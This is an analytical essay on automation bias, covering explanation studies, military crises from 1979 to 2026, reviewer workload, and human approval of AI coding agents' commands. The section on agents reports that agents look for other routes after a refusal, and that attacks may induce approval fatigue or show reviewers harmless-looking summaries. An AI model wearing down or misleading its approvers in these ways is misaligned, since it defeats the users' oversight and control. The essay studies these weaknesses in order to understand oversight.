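Many researchers hoped that explanations would expose a machine's mistakes, since a person who sees a bad reason can reject the conclusion. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people on three tasks. In two, participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive. In the third, they answered the law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants.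 Some participants saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score, while others also saw an explanation. The reviews came with a highlighted passage supporting the answer, and the law-school questions came with a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

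An explanation that highlights passages can be accurate and still mislead. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, a system that wrongly classifies it as positive can highlight the praise, and a reader who stops there will miss the complaint. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer when the AI was unsure. This made people less inclined to agree with doubtful answers, but not significantly more accurate.

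The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, explanations improved accuracy by about 5%. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and seeing obvious errors may have made them more sceptical. Every group with AI help saw confidence scores, so the experiment cannot show how much the scores contributed.

Romeo and Conti similarly conclude from their 35 studies that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often do not make decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias. In one of the studies, 92 radiologists read mammograms, some with heatmaps showing which areas had influenced an AI system. The heatmaps helped when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, although the groups did not differ significantly overall. Other studies found that complex explanations overloaded people and that very simple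 ones were especially misleading when the AI was wrong.

Romeo and Conti summarize varied experiments and do not estimate how much harm explanations do. They also excluded conference papers, including the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, although computer scientists publish much of their research at conferences. That experiment agrees with their conclusion, so the conclusion does not seem to depend on which studies they included.

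### Explanations that make checking easier

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Suppose a machine classifies a maze as solvable. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the machine draws the route, the person only has to check that it crosses no walls. An explanation of which features of the maze influenced the machine would not help the person check the answer, even if it were accurate.

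Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation allowed people to verify the machine's answer, and in all five the person and machine together did better than either alone. In the other 24 it did not, and the team did better than either alone in only three. Even in those three, the explanations may have added nothing, because people did as well with just the machine's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, which may have made the pattern look stronger.

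Better evidence comes from varying the effort of checking within a single task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its route, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

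People who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers in the largest mazes. Seeing it made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, perhaps because it saved less work. Directions in words, such as "left, up, right", were harder to follow than a highlighted line and did not reduce over-reliance. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

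These results fit the checking rule, because the explanation helped by making the output easier to check. Some over-reliance in other experiments may therefore have been a reasonable response to explanations that took as long to check as the original problem took to solve.

The maze is a favourable case, though, because the explanation always exposed the error. In one version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But software that can detect an illegal route could reject the answer itself. Errors in a medical diagnosis are seldom so easy to see.

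Explanations that let people check a machine's answer are more likely to help them catch false alarms than to prevent omission errors. A system that reports a tumour can mark the place for a radiologist to inspect. When it reports no tumour, it has no particular place to mark, so the radiologist would have to search the whole image to check.

When a machine answers a factual question, a quotation from a trustworthy source lets people check what the answer was based on. In an emergency, the original photograph with its time and place, or the sensor reading that triggered an alarm, could serve the same purpose. However, a quotation can be accurate even when its source is wrong.

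### Other reasons to explain an output

Explanations may also help when people ignore a good machine. In tests on recorded calls, the Copenhagen software recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cases than those without them. Hildt reports that the dispatchers who received alerts seem to have tended to neglect them, and suggests that the lack of any explanation may have been one reason.

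Nobody has tested that suggestion. The software also raised a relatively large number of false alerts, each of which could send an ambulance away from someone who needed it. If explanations do make people more willing to accept an output, they would help in such a case, provided that following the software more often would do more good than harm. Explanations would be a crude remedy, because people might also accept more false alerts.

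Hildt lists further reasons for wanting explanations in medicine, including the detection of biased systems, informed consent and accountability. An engineer who studies a system's explanations for a month may find a fault that no doctor would notice during a consultation. Explanations may therefore still be useful for finding faults, even if evidence shows that they do not improve immediate decisions.

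An explanation of a machine's output may itself be unreliable. Hildt describes a study by Shad and colleagues in which three neural networks classified brain scans by the severity of dementia, each with an accuracy of over 82%. The researchers explained the results with LIME, a method that approximates a complicated model with a simpler one around a particular case. The brain regions that LIME identified as important only partly overlapped across the networks. A doctor who saw the explanation for one network would not know whether it was correct, or that LIME had identified partly different regions for a similarly accurate network.

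### Counting one output several times

When several people pass on one machine's output, it can look like several independent pieces of evidence.

Suppose a system that reads satellite images reports that a country has moved missiles out of storage. Before the report, an officer had put the chance of this at 1%. The system is ten times as likely to report this if the missiles have moved as if they have not, so the odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%.

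Now suppose the officer never sees the system's report, but receives an analyst's summary, a warning from an allied government and a news story. All three repeat the system's output without naming the system as their source. If the officer treats them as independent and gives each the weight that the system's report deserved, the odds become 1,000 to 99, a probability of 91%. The correct figure is still 9%, because the three accounts add no evidence beyond the system's output.

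This is an extreme form of the shared errors that can arise when two systems learn from similar data. Two such systems may sometimes disagree, but if one copy of an output is wrong, all the copies are. The officer may not be able to tell that they are copies, since each writer uses different words and may leave out the source. A cautious phrase such as "possible movement" can become "movement" as writers reword it.

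A second report adds evidence if its author checked the first. Suppose the analyst looked at the image and would pass on every correct output but only half of the false ones. The analyst's summary then doubles the odds that the output is correct to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. The officer therefore needs to know where the report began and what each person examined for themselves.

Assuming that every report is a copy is also dangerous. If the analyst, the ally and the journalist had each relied on separate, equally strong evidence, 91% would have been correct, and an officer who stayed at 9% would have ignored a serious threat. When the sources are unknown, asking the analyst what the summary is based on may be more useful than waiting for a fourth report.

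## Real crises in which people had to judge a machine's output

Six military cases from 1979 to 2026 give some idea of how people judge machines when the danger is real. No laboratory can reproduce the stakes of a missile warning, but an experimenter knows what the machine got wrong and what each participant could see. After a real emergency, investigators have to reconstruct both from recordings, documents and the memories of people who may face blame. Fewer of the six cases are clear examples of automation bias than one might expect.

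### False warnings at NORAD, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the Pentagon and two other American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981), the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, traced the alarm to a test scenario that had got into the live warning system. The scenario's writers had meant it to look realistic, so studying the screens more closely would not have exposed the error.

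Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations that would have detected real missiles, and none had detected any. The alarm lasted about six minutes, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report to the Senate by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater. During that time, missile crews received a preliminary warning and at least ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

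The second alarm came at night on 3 June 1980. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and more 18 seconds later. NORAD told the command that it had no sign of an attack. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles on their way, while the Pentagon's screens showed launches from submarines. Bomber crews boarded their aircraft and started the engines. A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the alarm. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other centres messages that gave the number of missiles as zero, and the chip had turned some of the zeros into twos. The fault recurred three days later.

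Neither alarm is good evidence of automation bias. In both cases, officers took only reversible steps while they sought evidence from outside the system that had raised the alarm. Judging by the earlier calculation about rare attacks, people should respond this way. The steps still carried some risk, because Soviet officers who noticed them might have made preparations of their own. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to President Carter about the 1979 alarm.

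Hart and Goldwater counted 147 occasions in 18 months on which these officers had to assess whether a signal might be an attack, apart from 3,703 routine reviews. So many false alarms gave the officers good reason to doubt the next one. They could also have made the officers slow to believe a real warning, but no attack came to test that.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. It gave these reports its highest reliability rating. A missile would take about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders would need much of that time to respond, so Petrov had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm.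 The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flare of rocket engines.

Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he distrusted a system he thought the military had rushed into service. He told the BBC in 2013 that another group of operators had registered no missiles, although the procedure was to rely on the computer. Ground radar showed nothing either, but this was hardly evidence in the first few minutes, because real missiles would not yet have risen above the radar's horizon.

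The political situation gave Petrov some reason to believe the warning. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and relations with the United States were at their worst in years. But he relied more on the pattern of the supposed attack, which fitted a malfunction better than a war.

He did not give the machine too much weight, but he may have been less sure than his report implied, since he later put the odds at about even. Even at those odds, telling his superiors that the alarm was false could still have been reasonable. Five missiles could have killed a great many people, but they could not have destroyed the Soviet Union's ability to strike back, so waiting for the radar would have left its leaders most of their options. Reporting the alarm as real might have led them to launch missiles that nobody could recall.

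The story depends heavily on Petrov's own recollections, and the Soviet government published no inquiry. The story became public only in the 1990s, after his former commander described it. How close the world came to war is also disputed. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a warning from a single system could never have been enough to decide to launch.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

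On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards the ship, and they misreported its altitude. Recordings from Aegis, the cruiser's radar-based combat system, correctly showed the aircraft climbing steadily through about 12,000 feet.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and it had received warnings of possible attacks over the holiday weekend. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had taken off from. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the *Stark*, which never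 fired back.

The crew's first mistake was to misidentify the aircraft. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code. A crewman reported a code associated with F-14s, although the airliner was sending a civilian one. Fogarty concluded that the equipment was probably still set to query the area around Bandar Abbas, and so had picked up a military aircraft there. The crew also checked a timetable but did not find the flight. The flight had left 27 minutes late, and the ship's clocks were not on Iranian time.

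After that, a crewman began calling out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. Fogarty's investigators suggested that stress and expectation had distorted what people saw, a process they called "scenario fulfillment". Aegis had also given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft that was descending far away. Later analysts have proposed that someone typed in the old number and read the American aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

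The crew of the *Vincennes* would have done better to trust Aegis on the aircraft's altitude, although writers on automation sometimes use the case as a warning against trusting machines. The crew's error was closer to under-reliance, though nobody seems to have read the correct figure and rejected it. The captain's large screens did not show altitude, so he depended on his crew, who had to read successive figures off small displays and work out whether they were rising. Training people to be more sceptical of the system would not have helped with this. Fogarty's report led the Navy to look at the displays.

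The identification of the aircraft is a less clear-cut case. The equipment reported a real code from a military aircraft, but the crewman assigned it to the wrong aircraft. Accepting a reading without asking where the instrument was pointing is in a sense a commission error, and there was contrary evidence. The captain of the frigate *Sides*, which was nearby and tracking the misidentified aircraft, judged it no threat, partly because it was not using the radar expected of an attacking fighter. But he was not in a gun battle, so comparing the two captains can't separate the effect of judgement from that of circumstances.

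### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft, 2003

The strongest historical evidence of automation bias comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot, an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, destroyed two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both men on board. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

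In the first case, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar and would have been aimed at the battery. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry (2004), the crew queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had limited information about which aircraft were in the air.

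The inquiry found that the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, covering weapons from all over the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. It also found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, without focusing on how to recognise false alarms.

In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating style as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. But in the war with Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for an anti-radiation missile, it would have produced about four false tracks over the war. If Iraq had fired one such missile, four of the five tracks classified as anti-radiation missiles would have been friendly aircraft,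 even if the system had performed well in tests.

So the crew probably gave the classification more weight than it deserved. Whether that makes them biased depends on what they could have known. The silent transponder seemed to confirm the threat, and the crew had no radio picture to contradict it. They knew that many friendly aircraft were flying, but the Army had taught them to discount that, and people who believe a missile is a minute away from their own radar have strong reasons not to wait. Jovchevski and colleagues excuse people when contrary information is practically out of reach. By that standard, much of the fault lay with those who wrote the criteria, designed the training and sent the battery into the field without its communications.

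In the F/A-18 case, the system again displayed a missile that did not exist, but the mistake was of a different kind. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, describes how an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The unit was in automatic mode, so the missiles fired as soon as they could. By Scharre's account, the officer had accepted a false track but had not decided to shoot it down, and could not exercise judgement over that decision without knowing that the machine was about to make it.

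### The Chinese cargo ship, 2026

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, describes an error that nearly led to an armed boarding. The account relies on unnamed sources, four of them according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*. US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, gave AFP no immediate comment, and no official document has confirmed the story.

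According to sources cited in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst for US special operations forces asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest in the spring, during the American war with Iran. The chatbot's answer, which combined public information with secret intercepts, was that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. The article reports that aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely, found that a chatbot had helped to produce it, and called off the operation.

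Press accounts differ over what the chatbot did. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes a made-up conclusion, while other outlets write that the chatbot misidentified the material. The difference matters for judging the analyst, because a careful reader of the manifest should notice an invented item. But if the manifest listed industrial parts that could also be used in a weapons programme, the chatbot might have made a bad guess that an analyst could have made without it. CNN could not find out what the cargo was.

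If the account is right, the analyst probably made a commission error, and automation bias is a plausible explanation. The analyst had access to the underlying intelligence, and because a cargo ship moves slowly, the delay from checking should have mattered little compared with the danger of a clash with China. However, TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* points out that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had introduced an error. The analyst may have looked at the intercepts and found them ambiguous.

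The commanders, by contrast, received a document that looked like any other intelligence report, and officials seem to have discovered only later that a chatbot had contributed to it. If the commanders didn't know that a machine had produced the conclusion, they couldn't have given it extra weight for that reason. They trusted an analyst, as commanders normally do. The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because the standard format removed a clue that the report needed checking. This gave the report more authority than it deserved, as happens when several writers repeat an output without naming its source.

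Officials stopped the operation before the step that would have been hardest to undo, much as American officers had in 1979 and 1980. But NORAD's officers knew which stations to call and called them at once. Nobody has explained why officials looked again at the report on the ship. It would be reassuring if they did so because a check was required before any boarding, but not if one officer just happened to have doubts.

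### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

Early accounts differed on AI's role. Some critics immediately blamed it. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed humans. Military Times reported preliminary findings that Central Command had drawn up the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. For months it was unclear whether Maven, the military's targeting software, had nominated the school.

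The fullest later account is a Bloomberg report, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg's reporters spoke to officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. Maven, made by the company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data to help staff choose and process targets. Staff entered the site, still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven along with other possible targets, and it became one of the targets recommended for the first day. The account does not establish whether Maven picked out the school or staff used the software to compile a list that they had largely chosen themselves.

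Considerable evidence contradicted the listing. Satellite images showed walls and separate entrances by 2017, and brightly painted walls and a football pitch in 2018. An American analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, staff reviewed the building again in later years without updating that database.

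The officials told Bloomberg that some personnel at Central Command had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. If they took the lack of a warning to mean that the listing was current, they made an omission error. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that nothing indicated a fault in its software. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that Maven previously lacked an adequate check of this kind.

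If a system doesn't check for a problem, the lack of a warning is no evidence that the problem is absent. Suppose 20 of 1,000 entries in a target database are out of date. Staff who believe that software catches 90% of such entries will expect only two among those it hasn't flagged. If the software doesn't check dates at all, all 20 remain. The staff then think the chance that an entry is out of date is about a tenth of what it really is, even though the software is working as designed.

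The people reviewing the site were short of time, but unlike Petrov and the Patriot crew, they were not responding to an apparent incoming attack. The officials said that the demand for an overwhelming opening assault, in which American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in a day, had reduced the time to finalise targets. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The building had been a school for years, and staff could have looked at recent images of it in the weeks before the war, which would have taken very little effort relative to the lives at stake.

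The Pentagon had also cut the staff who looked for such errors. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. The officials were unsure whether a review would have caught the mistake. Armed forces have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA identified the wrong building, and the databases meant to prevent such strikes did not have the embassy's current address.

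The case for automation bias at Minab is therefore plausible but incomplete. The officials spoke of "some" personnel, and the public account does not show that those people handled this target or could have seen the analyst's note. Several of those involved would also benefit from a particular explanation. A software company would prefer to blame the data, and officers might prefer to blame the software or the staff cuts. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, a conclusion that does not depend on whether automation bias was the cause.

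The Pentagon's report might settle some of this. It has been nearly complete for months, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says senior officials intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. Until the report is released, the best account of what people expected from Maven will be anonymous.

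### What such cases cannot show

Investigations usually begin because something went wrong. Suppose machines give officers 100 wrong outputs, and the officers catch 95 before any harm is done. If inquiries examine only the other five, every investigated case will involve an officer who followed a wrong output, and a reader might conclude that officers always do. Studying more cases of this kind would not show how often people make this mistake unless someone also counted the errors they caught.

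Errors that people catch seldom leave much of a record. Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him for leaving the log blank during the alarm, when he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that errors comparable to the one about the Chinese ship had happened before. The public doesn't know how many there were or how people caught them. Hart and Goldwater's count of NORAD's alarms is unusual because it includes the ones that came to nothing.

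Correct reliance leaves even less evidence. The Patriot crews that intercepted Iraqi missiles had received the same training to trust the system as the crew that shot down the Tornado. An inquiry into the Tornado alone would find that this trust led to two deaths but would miss the lives saved when other crews relied on the system.

Knowing the outcome also changes how investigators see the evidence. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known historical conflict. Those who were told how it ended rated that ending as more likely than those who were not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Someone who knows that the building in Minab was a school will see the football pitch as an obvious warning, but an analyst looking through hundreds of sites would have seen it as one of many features, and one that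 a military site could also have.

To judge fairly whether people ignored a cue, we need to know how often the same cue appears when nothing is wrong. Suppose analysts log changes at 500 military sites, and only ten of those sites have stopped being military. Each note then has a 2% chance of concerning a site that is wrongly listed. That is still ample reason to look again before a strike, because a mistaken strike would do so much harm and a new image is so easy to get. But it doesn't justify calling the analyst's colleagues blind for failing to recognise that one note out of 500 mattered.

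Even a thorough inquiry may be unable to separate automation bias from the other causes. The Tornado might have survived if its transponder had worked, if the battery had had its radios, if the software's criteria had been narrower, or if the battery's crew had waited. Each of these was a cause in that sense, and the record does not show whether changing only the crew's trust in the machine would have prevented the deaths.

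## Workload, shared responsibility and the approval step

In several of these military cases, people who did not operate the machine had decided how many staff would check its output, how much time those staff would have and what training they would get. Such decisions can turn a competent person's approval into a formality.

If a machine makes 1,000 proposals a day and a proper review of each takes ten minutes, reviewing them all takes about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight hours each. Three reviewers would have 24 hours between them, which is 86 seconds per proposal without breaks. An organisation that employs three reviewers and still requires approval for every proposal has in effect decided that most proposals will not get a proper review.

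The three reviewers might do better to spend ten minutes on each of 144 proposals and approve the other 856 unread. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 are wrong, a full review catches 60% of errors, and an 86-second look catches 5%. Looking briefly at all 1,000 catches one error. If the reviewers can pick out 144 risky proposals that include half of the errors, reviewing those fully catches six. But they would have to sign off on 856 proposals they had not read, which would look like negligence after an accident.

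A team can also have enough hours and still fall behind, because proposals arrive unevenly. Suppose an average of five proposals arrive an hour and one reviewer can handle six. If arrivals and review times vary at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 50 minutes before a review begins. If arrivals rise to 5.7 an hour, the average wait is over three hours. The reviewer then feels pressure to hurry.

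### Targeting in Iran and Gaza

According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 Iran war, ten times as many as had been possible before Maven. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war, so each person was doing the work of about a hundred.

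We cannot infer from the capacity calculation how long anyone spent on each of the 1,000 targets. Armed forces choose many fixed targets well before they strike them, and the Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers or their hours.

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without making them less rigorous. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it, which leaves 18 minutes for analysis in a ten-hour job. If software assembled the data, an analyst could spend an hour on analysis and still finish nine hours sooner. But a commander could instead ask for 33 targets in the same ten hours, and the analyst would have no more time to think about each one than before.

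Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that this extra speed exceeded people's ability to validate targets, although American policy still requires humans to select every target. The Minab strike, its main evidence, only partly supports this argument, because the outdated listing had gone uncorrected for years before the rush began.

More specific claims about approval times come from Israel's war in Gaza. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli army used a system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. According to a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), officers early in the war did not have to examine the raw intelligence or check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally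 spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male.

Checking that a target is male catches very few kinds of error. If the system confused one man with another, the check would not reveal the mistake. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) refers to evidence that Lavender was wrong as much as 10% of the time. At that rate, 1,000 targets would include 100 mistakes. If ten of those were women, the check would stop those ten and let the other 90 through.

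In testimony to the Guardian that Ednews reposted, one officer described spending 20 seconds on each of dozens of targets. At that pace, sixty targets take 20 minutes, so a lack of time does not obviously explain such short checks unless the officer had a great deal of other work. The army had apparently not required more checking.

The Israeli military disputes this account. In a reply quoted by the AI Incident Database, it said that under its rules "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify targets. According to The Conversation, the military also described Lavender as "simply a database" and denied using an AI system to identify operatives. Abraham's sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot tell how typical their experience was. But the rule does not refute them, because commanders can accept a 20-second look even when the rules require an independent examination. Records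 of which files the officers opened, and for how long, would be much better evidence than either side's statements.

### Habituation and the Therac-25

People respond less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence, an effect psychologists call habituation. A nurse who is used to an alarm can ignore it, but an approval prompt usually stops the work until somebody answers it, so people who are used to the prompt answer it without reading it.

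The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, often halted with a poorly explained error message, according to an opinion piece in Military Times by Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service. Operators had to press P to proceed, and they did this dozens or hundreds of times a day. The machine also had serious software flaws, and six patients received overdoses, three of them fatal. In one case, the operator restarted the machine several times without knowing that each restart delivered another overdose.

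Dickerson emphasises habituation, but a fully alert operator might have made the same mistake, because the messages did little to distinguish a dangerous fault from a trivial one and the manufacturer insisted that overdoses were impossible. Suppose one halt in 10,000 is dangerous and a death counts as a loss of $10 million. By the checking rule, a check that always revealed the danger would be worth $1,000 per halt, which easily justifies waiting several minutes each time, but a check that could not reveal it would be worth nothing, however carefully the operator did it.

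### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents are programs, usually built on language models, that carry out tasks such as editing files and running commands. Many ask the user for permission before they act. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. This does not prove that they are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests.

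To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier that Anthropic developed to replace these prompts blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

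Adding the testers to the classifier would have helped very little. They refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier its default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. A classifier that blocked every command would also score 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands its classifier blocked in this experiment. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between testers, since those who approve commands quickly may get through more prompts. Testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so habituation during the session cannot explain most of the misses. Some testers may have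 had the habit before the session, and others may not have understood the command.

A command can be hard to understand even for someone who reads it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions went ahead without individual approval, often because the user had turned the prompts off. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Like accident inquiries, these reports leave out cases where approval worked.

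People reject proposals more often when they are able to judge them. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of this difference is probably a matter of taste, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another.

Refusing a request once may not be enough. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. Suppose a tired user has a 20% chance of approving each harmful request, and the agent asks for the same thing in five different ways. The chance that the user approves at least one is 67%. The study also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working. If a user approves requests without reading them, software that interprets approval as trust could then ask for permission less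 often.

An attacker could exploit approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have both identified it as a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to induce it or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

### What rising approval rates can show

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for habituation in ordinary work in *Habituation at the Gate*, following 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not just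 become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation. They argue that reviewers whose trust had risen for good reason would still have inspected the code as closely as before. Under the checking rule, however, those reviewers would inspect less, because a lower chance of error makes each check less valuable. Reviewers also have less to comment on when they approve something, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if inspection had not changed. The companies behind the agents updated them during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the code improved.

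The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues attribute this to longer queues rather than longer inspection, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. The study would be much stronger if it had counted the faults that reviewers let through at the beginning and the end. Anthropic's experiment is stronger on this point because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

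If people stop reading what they approve, an organisation may misjudge how much it has delegated. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than the organisation's policy allows.

### Accountability and the second pair of eyes

An organisation might try to keep reviewers attentive by making them answer for their decisions. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Accountability made no significant difference to the pilots whom Mosier and colleagues tested, perhaps because pilots already answer for their passengers' lives.

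Reviewers may also check less when they are accountable for speed, as when a manager counts their approvals per hour. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that a reviewer who benefits when the output is approved has an incentive not to intervene.

Adding a second reviewer, another obvious safeguard, may not reduce automation bias. Skitka compared two-person crews with people working alone in the second of the studies she reported to NASA. In the published version, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues report that crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation failed to report, and as likely to follow its wrong directives. Later studies by the same group found that automation bias also persisted in crews of professional pilots.

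A second person should help a great deal if the two make independent errors. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report. Two such students watching independently would both miss only about 17%. The crews did no better than individuals, so their members must have tended to miss the same events, perhaps because both were waiting for the same prompt.

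Each person may also check less because the other is there. In the earlier checking example, a check reduced the average loss by 12 and cost 5. If a colleague will catch 60% of the errors anyway, a second check saves only 4.8, slightly less than it costs, so a reviewer who is sure that the colleague is checking can reasonably skip it. If both reason this way, both approve without checking.

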